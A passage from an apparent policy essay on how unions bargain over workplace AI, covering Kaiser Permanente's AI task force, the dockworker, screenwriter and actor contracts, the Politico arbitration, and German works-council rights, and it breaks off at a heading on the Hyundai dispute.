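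Managers most often said they wanted speed. The unions wanted to be involved early and argued that this would save time, because Kaiser had sometimes bought tools before asking the people who would use them and then run into problems. Both sides agreed that workers should have input but disagreed about when it should begin. The unions took "inception" to mean when someone defines a problem and starts looking for solutions. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning, after Kaiser had chosen a product.

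The managers had reasonable grounds. Some purchases involve confidential information, judging software takes specialist knowledge, and many parts of Kaiser buy it. One manager warned that a contractual promise to involve workers from the start would lead to grievances, because pilots begin in so many places that it would be hard to tell whether workers had been involved early enough. But Kaiser's head of AI, Daniel Yang, had told the subgroup to define the problem before choosing a solution. Nurses who join at that stage can point out that patients are waiting because there are too few nurses, whereas at implementation they can only suggest better settings for the tone-of-voice tool.

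The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. The two sides also argued over who could override an AI recommendation. Managers pointed out that licensed clinicians are already legally responsible for their decisions, but many of the people the unions represent are unlicensed.

The subgroup rejected several simpler arrangements before settling on a new national task force. Managers at first thought existing procedures were enough, but the subgroup accepted that these often didn't pick up workers' concerns until late. Union members suggested joining Kaiser's technology committees, but managers objected that those committees discuss confidential and financial matters. An existing task force on costs was too busy to take on AI, and the partnership's regional councils varied too much.

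Interest-based bargaining works badly when people hide their interests. Some union representatives suspected that managers did not want more committees but would not say so. Some managers told the researchers privately that they saw little value in some of the existing joint committees. Few of the managers present decided what technology Kaiser buys, so the unions spent much of the time persuading people who could not make the decisions the unions cared about.

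### What Kaiser promised

Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions approved the final text of *AI and Technology* in August 2025. It provides for a task force of five union and five management members, and calls for the unit-based teams to propose uses for new technology.

| Subject | What Kaiser agreed to | What Kaiser did not agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Systems affecting two or more of its regional markets | Share its plans with the task force and discuss them | Wait for the task force's approval |
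| The task force's recommendations | Provide a forum for making them | Follow them, or give reasons for rejecting them |
| Employees' input | Incorporate it in stages that "may include" identifying problems and designing solutions | Involve workers at any particular stage |
| AI that monitors productivity or performance | Inform the union, "per local practice" | Give a fixed period of notice, or seek consent |
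| Human judgement | Allow people to evaluate and intervene "as appropriate" | Give all staff a right to override AI |
| Ideas from unit-based teams | Provide training and track the ideas | Pay for them or adopt them |

The unions gained information and the chance to give input and make recommendations, but no power to stop or delay a system. The agreement has no rule for breaking a tie on the task force, but it has little need for one because the task force only advises. The agreement is weaker in one respect than the European Union's minimum rules, because it does not entitle workers' representatives to a reasoned response. Its strengths are that the task force is permanent and can discuss technology that Kaiser is only considering buying.

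Local unions also keep their existing rights to notice and bargaining over a system's effects. Discussion at the task force does not replace these rights, and the older protection against layoffs remains in force. That protection may be why the subgroup spent so little time on job security. It also gives Kaiser's workers more reason to be candid than the insurer's handlers have.

Some of the unions' descriptions overstated the agreement's text on AI. The Alliance of Health Care Unions' *Highlights of the 2026 Alliance-KP Agreement* (2026) told members they had won guardrails against bias and misuse, and a commitment that AI would "support—not replace—workers". The text contains no promise that AI will not replace anyone, and Kochan and colleagues concluded that its statement of values does not set clear, enforceable guardrails. UNAC/UHCP's *2025 Kaiser Bargaining National Tentative Agreements*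 (2026), a summary by a large nurses' union in the Alliance, was more accurate in calling the result a "mutual understanding" that workers have a voice.

Notice of monitoring is the firmest promise in the text, but unions have limited means of enforcing it. If Kaiser introduces a monitoring tool without telling a local union, the union can dispute this only through the procedure in its local contract, not under the national agreement. The duty to give notice also follows local practice, so a union at a site where managers have rarely given notice may struggle to show that they broke the promise.

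Enforcement became more uncertain in March 2026, when Kaiser and the unions split their national agreement. American labour law distinguishes *mandatory* subjects such as pay, on which either side can insist on bargaining, from *permissive* ones, which either side may decline to discuss. The parties moved mandatory subjects into local contracts and permissive ones into a new document, the Partnership Addendum. OFNHP (2026), a union of nurses and other health workers in the Northwest, told its members that the AI terms would go into the Addendum, but Kochan and colleagues report that the parties attached them to each local contract. If OFNHP is right, its members can file grievances under their local contracts over pay but probably not over the AI terms.

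Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), made to unions in the Northwest and Hawaii that March, would end the Addendum's first term on 31 December 2026. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the Addendum would then last as long as the underlying partnership agreement. The proposal would also bar arbitration of national disputes filed after the old national agreement expired. Read literally, that includes any future national dispute about AI, although the negotiators may have meant only disputes from the months of conflict.

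### The strikes and the task force

That conflict was mainly over pay, according to *Kaiser Permanente Strike Activity Has Ended* (2025), a notice from LACERA, Los Angeles County's pension fund. The national contract expired on 30 September 2025, and several Alliance unions struck for five days in October. The two sides had already settled the AI terms in August.

Kaiser then left the national talks on 15 December 2025, according to the unions' petition, *The Alliance will not be divided! It's time for a fair contract!*. Four days later Henley, Chavez and colleagues (2025), the leaders of the Alliance's bargaining committee, wrote to Kaiser's chief executive that only a new national agreement could resolve the situation. Kaiser Permanente attributed the breakdown to a lack of real progress on economic issues at the national table, despite more than 1,000 national and local sessions. In January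 it moved every open issue to talks with individual unions.

About 31,000 Kaiser workers in California and Hawaii walked out on 26 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Health Staff Strike Over Unfair Labor Practice Claims* (2026). They returned after four weeks. UNAC/UHCP's *Contracts & Bargaining* (2026) credited the strike with significant movement in its last 48 hours, but the general pay rise was still the 21.5 per cent that Kaiser had offered in October. On 16 April, Kaiser's human resources chiefs announced that workers had approved 52 local contracts (Holmes and Peasnall, *Alliance union agreements ratified*, 2026).

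The AI terms survived all this. Kaiser and the unions were supposed to set up the task force within 120 days of ratification, or by about mid-August. In July Kochan and colleagues still described its launch as a next step, and urged Kaiser to appoint to it the executives who choose technology. In September MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reported that Kaiser was upgrading the database that tracks teams' projects, so that staff across the organisation could see AI pilots. Little is publicly known about what the task force has done. Kaiser and the unions also agreed to discuss how to "reconstitute" their whole partnership, in talks due to end on 31 December unless both sides extend them.

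### Whether consultation is a show

Critics say that consultation without power is mainly a way to get workers to accept decisions managers have already made. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), a classic essay on American city planning, classed informing and consulting people as tokenism, because officials can hear them out and then ignore them. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a far-left outlet hostile to the union leadership, makes the harsher charge that the partnership has turned union officials into a "co-administrator" of Kaiser's cost-cutting.

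Parts of the Kaiser agreement fit this criticism. Union representatives told the subgroup that their personal relationships with staff would help calm fears about AI, and managers seemed to agree. The task force's jobs include advising on communications about AI. Its expected outcomes include "successful, accelerated, and sustainable implementation", but not a decision not to use a system.

Reassuring workers is deceptive only if the reassurance is false. If a system is good and staff have had a real chance to examine it, it is reasonable for them to accept it. A better test of the consultation is whether Kaiser ever changes or drops a system because workers objected.

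It seems to have done so for nurses outside the Alliance, who belong to the California Nurses Association. The tests of the tone-of-voice tool ended in November 2024, after nurses signed a petition asking for more transparency and a say, although union representatives heard that managers might bring it back. The Markup also reports that the union stopped a pilot that would have used cameras to replace the nurses who sit with confused patients. In both cases workers seem to have got what they wanted without a veto, but they needed organised pressure and Kaiser had already begun to act.

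Formal rights have worked less well. The nurses' contract requires Kaiser to notify the union about new technology, but the union says Kaiser sometimes does not. A separate group, the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, has members on a committee that discusses AI with Kaiser. It still complains that managers too often introduce AI without notice or input, and it asks workers to report any they come across. The unions' claims are hard to check because Kaiser declined to give The Markup a list of its AI systems.

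Another union turned down a committee like the Alliance's. In June 2026, two Kaiser executives told mental health staff that the National Union of Healthcare Workers had rejected a joint AI committee that could provide "input and recommendations" (Sims and Smith, 2026, *Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation*). Newsday reported that about 2,400 of these workers had struck for a day in March over fears that AI was replacing therapists. Kaiser denied that it was, and said AI would not make care decisions. By September, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors had adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit AI in mental health services (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). These therapists fear for their jobs and also want a say, so their refusal does not show that an advisory committee would fail where jobs are secure.

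Kochan and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They argue that workers' voice needs both structure and power, meaning regular bodies in which workers can influence decisions and enough leverage to make the employer willing to compromise. This seems right, because workers without a regular body tend to find out late, as the nurses did, and if they lack leverage, managers can ignore the body's recommendations. But Kochan and colleagues' argument means that consultation alone is not enough, and that its value depends on how strong the union is.

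The Alliance's leverage over AI is modest for now. Many of its new contracts run until 2029, and unions often cannot strike while a contract is in force. UFCW 770's *Kern Admin Reaches TA* reminded one group of Kaiser workers of this during the October strike. UFCW 770's parent union applied pressure another way, by suspending its part in the partnership's councils and committees. That could hurt Kaiser if it relies on the unions for ideas and for reassuring staff, but the unions would also lose their own source of information.

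A non-union employer would find the Kaiser arrangement hard to copy, although Kochan and colleagues think such employers can learn from it. The insurer could set up a committee of handlers to discuss its AI system, but it could dissolve the committee as soon as the handlers objected. The committee might also be illegal, because the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to dominate organisations that deal with them on workers' behalf. In the *Electromation* case of 1992, the National Labor Relations Board applied that rule to committees that a non-union manufacturer had created to discuss pay and absenteeism with its staff.

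## The view that unions should bargain over the terms on which AI is used

Many union leaders want workers to bargain over how an employer uses AI, who gains from it and what happens to the people it displaces, and to have the agreed terms written into a contract. Dockworkers on the American West Coast got a similar deal in October 1960, when their contract let employers bring in machines and paid the workers for allowing it. That is much more than workers get from Kaiser's task force, whose recommendations Kaiser does not have to follow.

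Supporters think contracts suit AI better than general laws do, because a contract can deal with what AI does to one occupation, such as copying an actor's face. If the employer breaks the contract, the union can go to arbitration, where a neutral person gives a binding ruling. Contracts also expire every few years, so the two sides can rewrite terms that new technology has made outdated.

### Two agreements on the docks

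In the 1950s, West Coast dockworkers still moved most cargo by hand, in sacks, crates and barrels. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, had won rules that capped the weight of each load, set a minimum size for each gang and sometimes made workers handle the same goods twice. Its president, Harry Bridges, came to believe that the union could not hold off machines forever and should sell these rules while they were still worth something.

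Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years and in return could drop most of the rules. Fully registered dockworkers got a promise that machines would not cause layoffs, a guaranteed minimum income if machines cut their hours, and $7,920 if they retired at 65 after 25 years' service. The members approved the deal by about two to one.

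Paul Hartman estimated in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969) that employers saved several times what they had paid under the agreement, which suggests that the union accepted too little. Workers also benefited. Trade grew so fast that nobody needed the income guarantee, and in 1966 the members shared out the unspent money. The shipping container was harder to settle, and in 1971 and 1972 the same union struck for a total of 134 days, partly over who would pack containers and who would operate the cranes.

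The agreement also left out partly registered dockworkers, known as B men. They did much of the heaviest work but could not vote on the deal or share in its guarantees.

East Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, which took a much harder line on automation in 2024. It broke off contract talks that June after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process lorries without its members. On 1 October about 45,000 dockworkers from Maine to Texas went on strike. They returned to work after three days with the promise of a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, and the two sides put off negotiating over automation until January.

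The contract that East Coast dockworkers ratified in February 2025 keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals. Employers may add partly automated equipment, but only with agreed staffing that includes new union jobs. The West Coast union gave up control over machines in return for security in 1960, whereas the East Coast union kept much of its control and also got the pay rise, so it has something close to a veto over full automation. It is hard to say how much this harms everyone else. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Port Infrastructure* (2024) that ports which had automated saw mixed effects on performance.

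Both unions could close a port overnight, and ships cannot easily go elsewhere. Claims handlers at the insurer have far less power, and they have no equivalent of the old dock rules, which employers would pay to remove. A contract clause on AI could give them such a rule, provided they win it before the insurer introduces the system.

### What the screenwriters won

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023 and made limits on AI one of its main demands. Without such limits, a studio could have used a chatbot to produce a rough script and then hired a writer to fix it at the rate for a rewrite, which is lower than the rate for an original script. The writer might also have had to share the credit.

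The 2023 contract prevents this by defining AI text as neither literary material nor source material, so a writer who works from it gets the pay and credit of a first writer. According to Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the contract also lets writers use AI if the company agrees, forbids companies to make them use it, and requires companies to disclose when material they give writers came from AI.

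The clause is clever because it bans nothing but removes much of the financial reason for replacing a writer's first draft. A general law on AI would probably not include it, since few other occupations have rules about who wrote the first draft. But the definition does not stop a studio from ordering fewer scripts.

The 2023 contract did not settle whether studios could use writers' scripts to train AI. The 2026 contract goes slightly further, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. Companies that license scripts for training a commercial system must tell the Guild in writing, and the Guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. These terms do not give writers a right to refuse or guarantee them a share of the money.

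The new contract also weakens the argument that frequent renewal keeps the terms current, because it runs for four years, until May 2030, instead of the usual three. The Writers Guild of America's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the negotiators accepted the longer term to get the contributions they needed for the members' health fund. Bargaining lets workers set their own priorities, and in 2026 the writers needed health insurance more than an early chance to reopen the AI terms.

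### An actor's face and other actors' jobs

SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, also struck in 2023. Its contract that year required producers to get an actor's informed consent, and generally to pay her, before making or using a *digital replica*, a computer copy of her face, body or voice. Producers could not use replicas just to avoid hiring background actors. They had to notify the union and bargain if they wanted to use a *synthetic performer*, an AI character that looks human but resembles no identifiable person.

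The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists many changes, and these matter most for consent and jobs.

| Use of AI | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Dubbing an actor into another language with her replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Altering a performance without asking again | Allowed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | Same, but only a script the actor had received by the last day she performed the scene counts |
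| Using a replica that the producer did not make | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | At least the daily minimum rate, plus repeat fees where a live performance would earn them |
| Using a synthetic performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | A strict timetable for both, and a test of "significant additional value" |

The test in the last row is stricter than it looks, because the producer must show that the synthetic performer adds value beyond what a digital replica of a real actor could. But producers agree only that they "do not intend" to use synthetic performers unless they meet this test. The penalty may matter more, because the union can seek damages that exceed what a human actor would have earned. A producer who breaks these terms therefore can't count on paying only an actor's fee.

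An actor can consent individually to a replica because it copies only her. Her freedom to refuse is limited, since a producer may prefer someone more willing. Under the 2026 terms, producers must have a business reason for asking to scan an actor, but they do not automatically have to tell her that reason.

No individual can refuse a synthetic performer in this way, because it does not have a real person's face. The actor who would have had the part may never find out that the part existed. Only a group can bargain over that loss, so the contract gives the union the right to bargain. The insurer's 80 handlers are in a similar position, since a system that settles claims can copy their work without any particular handler's permission.

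One actor's consent can also take work away from other people. If a film star lets a producer use her replica to dub her into German, a voice actor in Berlin loses a job. The contract protects the star's control over her voice but gives the voice actor no say. The 2026 terms address one conflict of this kind. During a strike, producers may not use an actor's replica if she could refuse to work and the use would need her consent. Otherwise production might continue through a strike, and the consent actors had given individually would weaken them as a group.

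Screen Daily reported that members approved the 2026 contract by 91.4 per cent on a turnout of 19.3 per cent, so about 18 per cent of eligible members voted for terms that bind everyone. The low turnout makes the vote weaker evidence that actors as a group accept the AI terms, though it may mean only that most members expected the deal to pass.

### Notice and bargaining at ZeniMax

Most AI clauses are simpler. In December 2023, Microsoft reached a tentative agreement on AI with the Communications Workers of America, covering a few hundred staff at its video game company ZeniMax. Microsoft had already published six principles for its use of AI, such as treating people fairly. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the agreement made these principles part of the contract, which gave workers a way to challenge violations.

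The ZeniMax contract may give the union less influence over new tools than Axios's account suggests. Axios says the contract requires negotiation before management deploys AI, but when CWA announced the tentative terms, it said ZeniMax would give notice where AI might affect members' work and "bargain those impacts upon request". That wording describes bargaining over AI's effects on workers (effects bargaining) rather than over whether to use it (decision bargaining).

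ZeniMax workers formed their union in January 2023 and ratified their first complete contract after more than two years of bargaining, according to Speed Matters' *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA members ratify historic first contract*.

### The Politico arbitration

NewsGuild, the main American union for journalists and part of CWA, has put AI clauses in more contracts than most unions have. Its president told Axios that between 85 and 90 of its contracts now include them. Marciniak cites a NewsGuild count of just over three dozen in May 2025, so the number has roughly doubled since.

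The best-known test of these clauses came at Politico, an American political news company whose journalists ratified their first contract in 2024. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) explains that under the contract, management must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially change members' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

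During the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate, Politico ran AI summaries of events near the top of its home page with no human editing. It also offered paying subscribers a tool called Capitol AI Report-Builder, which wrote unedited 500-word policy reports that cited its journalists' work. The union filed grievances in August 2024 and went to arbitration when management did not resolve them.

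Most of what is known about management's defence comes from its critics. According to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*, the deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, argued that AI should not have to meet journalists' ethical standards because programmers had created it. If he did argue this, accepting it would have made the ethics clause nearly worthless, since programmers create every AI tool.

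The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had not given the required notice or a chance to bargain over either product. He also found that the summaries contained uncorrected factual errors and that the reports contained "glaring errors". He accepted that AI was faster, but not that it could match people on accuracy and accountability.

After the ruling, the two sides spent months negotiating a remedy, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Politico agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to bring back the summaries.

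The union won everything it could reasonably have hoped for, but the ruling took 15 months and the remedy took longer. By then, an election campaign was over. Arbitration of this kind is too slow to prevent harm from a tool that a company can launch in a day, although the result may make other publishers more careful.

The contract also did not give the journalists a veto. Axios writes that Politico introduced the tools without the union's permission, but the contract required only notice and bargaining. Politico could probably have given the union 60 days' notice, bargained without reaching agreement and launched a version that editors checked. The clause on ethics and oversight may be more valuable than the one on notice and bargaining, because it would have barred unedited summaries even then.

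The union mentions no job losses from either tool in its accounts of the ruling. The journalists objected that nobody had consulted them and that the tools published errors under their employer's name, alongside the journalists' bylined work. Readers also had an interest in preventing those errors, and the contract gave the journalists a way to pursue the complaint.

### How many workers such contracts reach

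Contracts that mention AI are still uncommon, even in Europe, where unions are stronger. Marciniak reports that 20 per cent of European service-sector unions had a collective agreement on AI and that 42 per cent were discussing or negotiating one. He credits these figures to Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, but Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* takes the 20 per cent from a survey by Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues. They carried it out for UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, and the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, which published it as *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*.

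The Friedrich Ebert Stiftung says the survey covered 148 union representatives, and Eurofound says it covered 32 countries, which is an average of fewer than five people per country. The 20 per cent figure is also a share of unions, not workers, so a union with one agreement at one company counts as much as a union with an agreement for a whole industry. The figures are also getting old, since UNI Europa's *New studies show 42 per cent of trade unions are already negotiating* came out in March 2024 and more unions have probably reached agreements since.

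In October 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that UNI Europa had counted 23 agreements across Europe that mention *algorithmic management*, the use of software to schedule, monitor or evaluate workers. It also reported that unions cannot afford experts on algorithms. This seriously weakens the case for contracts, because a union that does not understand a system will struggle to write a good clause about it.

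Some of the agreements are nevertheless strong. According to Marciniak, the Danish cleaning platform Hilfr agreed with the union 3F in 2024 to treat its cleaners as employees and take responsibility for its algorithms' decisions. Cleaners can challenge those decisions through Denmark's ordinary system for labour disputes.

### Employers who refuse

A union cannot enforce a clause that the employer will not sign. Phan Nay reports that the union for staff at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, a public college, made three proposals in talks that began in October 2025. The union wanted to add AI to the contract's existing terms on technological change, set up a joint committee, and have the college disclose AI surveillance and let a person review any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI.

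The college refused. Chris Hudson, its vice-president of people, culture and inclusion, said AI changes too fast for employers and unions to agree on wording. He also said the college already had an AI council, though its members come from the college's leadership. The union was not persuaded, but AI was not among its top priorities, so it dropped the proposals rather than delay a settlement. The province's teachers asked only for a committee to discuss AI, and their union says the employer would not discuss even that.

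Hudson has a point about technical detail, since a clause that named particular chatbots would be out of date within months. But little in the college union's proposals depended on how AI works, and a person can review a dismissal no matter which software recommended it. Film crews in the same province have a contract that defines AI, requires consultation before a new tool is introduced and protects workers from liability if, for example, a tool they were told to use breaches copyright. Much of the wording dates from 2023, and Crystal Braunwarth, who represents the crews, says it still holds up but "definitely needs a revamp".

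More than 6,100 University of Toronto staff were preparing to strike in September 2026, after the university said it would save $20 million by not replacing people who left. Wexler (2026) reports in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* that the deal that averted the strike added job protections and a letter of intent on AI. The letter recognises the need to protect staff data, use human judgement in reviewing employment decisions, offer training and monitor how AI changes administrative work. It offers no outright protection against AI, and the job protections may well be worth more to the staff than the letter.

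### Stronger bargaining rights

If contracts work but employers can refuse them, one response is to give unions more power. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with close ties to unions, wants Congress to strengthen collective bargaining through bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. Its *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them act on that knowledge.

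Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Bobby Scott reintroduced the PRO Act in March 2025, according to NationofChange's *The PRO Act returns* (2025). The House passed earlier versions in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never did. The bill would fine employers that illegally obstruct unions, whereas present law mostly makes them pay lost wages. It would also stop employers from permanently replacing strikers. If a new union and an employer could not agree on a first contract after bargaining and mediation, arbitrators would write one, which could have shortened the long wait for a first contract at ZeniMax.

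The bill does not mention AI, and it would not settle whether an American employer must bargain over the decision to automate. A union with a stronger right to strike could demand an AI clause, but the employer might still be legally free to buy the system first. To require bargaining over that decision, supporters would need a further change in the law or a favourable ruling from the labour board or the courts.

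### Protecting the already protected

Critics can object that union contracts mostly help people who were already well placed, even if they accept everything that writers and dockworkers have won. Most American workers have no union. Even in journalism, where AI clauses have spread furthest, only about one in six employees of US news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a survey cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights*. A further 41 per cent said they would join one if they could.

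Contracts can also shift the harm onto workers they don't cover. If a newspaper cannot replace its staff reporters with AI, it may cut its freelancers instead. The B men of 1960 were in much the same position, since the contract that protected their coworkers from machines did not protect them. This is a strong objection to relying on contracts alone but a weaker one to having them, because removing the writers' clause would not help a claims handler who has no union.

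Defenders reply that terms won by one group can spread. The British Columbia film crews took much of their wording from contracts that other locals of their union had signed in 2023. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that Congress could easily turn union rules on AI into federal policy if it had the will. Human review of a dismissal, which makes sense in almost any job, would transfer more easily than a rule about script credits.

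Another answer is *sectoral bargaining*, in which unions and employers negotiate one agreement for a whole industry. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough and that sectoral agreements can help. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* also proposes industry standard boards, which typically bring workers, employers and government together to set minimum terms for an industry. Either arrangement could cover workplaces without a union and spread the cost of experts whom single unions cannot afford across the industry.

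Belgium has something close to this. Marciniak writes that its banks and insurers have linked AI training to funds that serve their whole industry. An older collective agreement also requires written information and consultation when new technology significantly affects jobs or working conditions. A Belgian insurer would owe its handlers at least that much. An American insurer would have no such duty until its handlers formed a union. Even with the PRO Act in force, forming one would take months and bargaining would take months more, and the insurer could sign its contract with the software vendor in the meantime.

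## The view that AI should enter a workplace only with workers' agreement

Some unions demand a veto over AI systems so that employers have to discuss them with workers before buying them. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, told the company that no humanoid robot could enter its plants without an agreement, and that summer its members went on strike. Works councils in Germany have a statutory right fairly close to a veto, but it covers only some decisions.

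Supporters of a worker veto argue that people's livelihoods matter to them at least as much as their property, and that no one should depend on a decision that someone else can make unchecked. They also argue that employers make fair offers only to people who can refuse.

### Why workers might need the power to refuse

In a 1972 article, the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished between property rules and liability rules. Under a *property rule*, nobody may take something without the owner's agreement, so a farmer can refuse even a generous offer from a developer who wants a field. Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or damage another person's property without permission if they pay a price set by a court or an official. Compulsory severance pay works like a liability rule, while supporters of a veto want a property rule for jobs. Nobody may take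 a claims handler's car without her consent, even for a fair price, but her employer can end her job, which is worth far more to her.

The obvious reply, which seems right, is that the handler doesn't own her job the way she owns her car. The insurer pays her wages out of its own money and can stop without her permission, just as a customer can stop eating at a restaurant without the owner's permission, even though the owner loses income. A handler's years of service may entitle her to compensation, but they hardly entitle her to keep drawing a wage for work the insurer no longer wants.

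Another argument rests on workers' freedom rather than on who owns the job. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. The slave of a kind master still has to worry about the master's mood. A claims handler whose employer could replace her with software in any month is in a much milder version of that position. Severance pay would reduce the harm of being replaced, but her employer could still replace her at will.

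Pettit's argument is a good reason for some check on the employer, but that check need not be a veto. Dismissal laws, independent arbitrators and a duty to give reasons also limit what an employer can do at will. A veto also gives the union power over the insurer's customers and people who would like to work there, without obliging the union to consider either group.

The bargaining argument is more convincing. An employer that can introduce a system without workers' agreement has to offer them only as much as the law, its reputation and the fear of a strike require. If the system can do the strikers' work, that fear is reduced. In 1960, West Coast dockworkers got $29 million because employers could not use machines freely until the union gave up its work rules. A legal veto would give similar bargaining power to workers who have never had such rules.

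### What a veto is worth

If the handlers had a veto, the insurer would have to pay the 80 who leave a total of between $7.2 million, their loss, and $12 million, its gain. That is $90,000 to $150,000 each. If the two sides split the $4.8 million surplus evenly, each of the 80 would get $120,000. Without the veto, the insurer keeps its $12 million if talks fail, so it has little reason to pay anything.

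The deal can still fall through if the union does not know how much the system is worth. Suppose the union thinks the insurer's gain is equally likely to be $8 million, $12 million or $16 million, and it makes one final demand.

| Union's demand | Chance that the insurer accepts | Handlers' average gain, after their losses |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 100% | $0.8 million |
| $12 million | 67% | $3.2 million |
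| $16 million | 33% | $2.9 million |

The union does best on average by demanding $12 million. But if the system is worth only $8 million, the insurer will refuse, and the two sides will lose a deal that would have made them $800,000 better off together. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side can see the other's figures, and a worthwhile deal may or may not exist, no voluntary bargaining procedure can rule out such failures without an outside subsidy. A veto would therefore do less damage if the union also had a right to see the insurer's figures.

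Giving each of the 200 handlers a separate veto would be much worse. The 80 who lose their jobs need $7.2 million between them, which leaves $4.8 million, or $40,000 for each of the 120 who stay. Those 120 lose no earnings, but any of them can stop the purchase. If each holds out for $50,000, the total comes to $13.2 million and the insurer drops the plan. Economists call this the *holdout problem*, and it can arise even when workers are not very greedy. If every handler independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a reasonable offer, the chance that all 200 accept is only about 13 per cent. A collective veto gives the insurer a single party to bargain with, but it lets a majority bind the 80 who would lose their jobs.

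Arbitration prevents deadlock, but it also takes away workers' power to refuse the system. Suppose arbitration costs each side $300,000, and if talks fail, the arbitrator will let the insurer introduce the system and order it to pay the handlers $9 million. The handlers will not settle for less than $8.7 million, and the insurer will not pay more than $9.3 million. The bargaining range shrinks from $4.8 million to $600,000, so neither side has much to gain by holding out.

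The result then depends on what the arbitrator considers fair. If the arbitrator awarded $2.5 million, the handlers would be $4.7 million worse off than if the system had never arrived, and they could not refuse it.

### Codetermination in Germany

Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils this kind of arbitrated right. Suppose the insurer's 200 handlers work in an office in Cologne and have elected a works council.

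The insurer must tell the council about its plans early enough for the council's views to affect them. A 2021 reform made explicit that this duty covers AI. The reform also made it easier for councils to hire experts. A council normally has to show that it needs an expert, but under the Act it no longer has to do so when it must assess AI. The employer pays, although it and the council still have to agree on the expert and the fee. The reform did not give councils a general right to refuse AI.

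A council's power to hold up a system comes mainly from section 87(1), number 6, which covers the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. Since the 1970s the Federal Labour Court has applied this to any device capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Most office software qualifies, because it records who did what and when. In 2018 the court declined to exempt even an attendance list in Excel. The insurer's system would qualify if it logged how long each handler took or how often she overrode its decisions.

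The right has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled against a works council that wanted to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. Employees used it in a web browser with private accounts, so the employer had no access to the records and could not use them to monitor anyone.

Where the right applies, the insurer and the council must agree before the insurer starts using the system. Their agreement might limit the data the system keeps, ban its use in disciplinary cases, or provide for a trial first. If the insurer starts using the system without an agreement, the council can ask a labour court to order the insurer to stop.

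Either side can take a deadlock to a *conciliation committee*. The two sides appoint equal numbers of members and agree on a neutral chair, often a labour judge. If they cannot agree, a court appoints the chair. The chair votes only if a first vote among the other members produces no majority, so the chair often casts the deciding vote. The committee must weigh the interests of the business against those of the employees. Its ruling takes the place of an agreement between the two sides, and the courts review it only on limited grounds. A council can therefore delay a system and win conditions on its use, but it cannot keep out a system that the committee thinks reasonable.

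The council has less power over the 80 jobs. Sections 111 and 112 require the insurer to negotiate over whether, when and how it makes a cut of this size. If the talks fail, the committee can propose a compromise but not impose one, and the insurer may go ahead. The committee can still impose a *social plan*, which compensates the people who lose their jobs. A common rule of thumb is half a month's pay for each year of service. A handler on $75,000 a year with ten years behind her would get $31,250, and 80 such handlers would get $2.5 million, about a third of their losses.

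| Decision | The works council's right | Who decides if talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an AI system | Information, discussion and expert advice | The employer |
| Using a system that can monitor staff | Codetermination | The conciliation committee |
| Guidelines for choosing whom to dismiss, including any that AI helps to write | Codetermination | The conciliation committee |
| Cutting 80 jobs | Negotiation | The employer |
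| Compensation for the job cuts | Codetermination | The conciliation committee |

Strictly speaking, none of these decisions needs the workers' agreement, because either the employer or the committee can make it without them. The insurer can decide alone to buy the system and cut the jobs, but it cannot set its own terms on monitoring, the guidelines for dismissals or compensation.

German law thus protects workers better from monitoring than from displacement. The council has codetermination rights over a tool that times handlers' phone calls, but perhaps not over a system that settles claims without a handler, because such a system may monitor nobody. Councils can sometimes win promises about jobs by offering a quick agreement on monitoring in return, but only if the employer is in a hurry. Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council.

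### The Hyundai dispute

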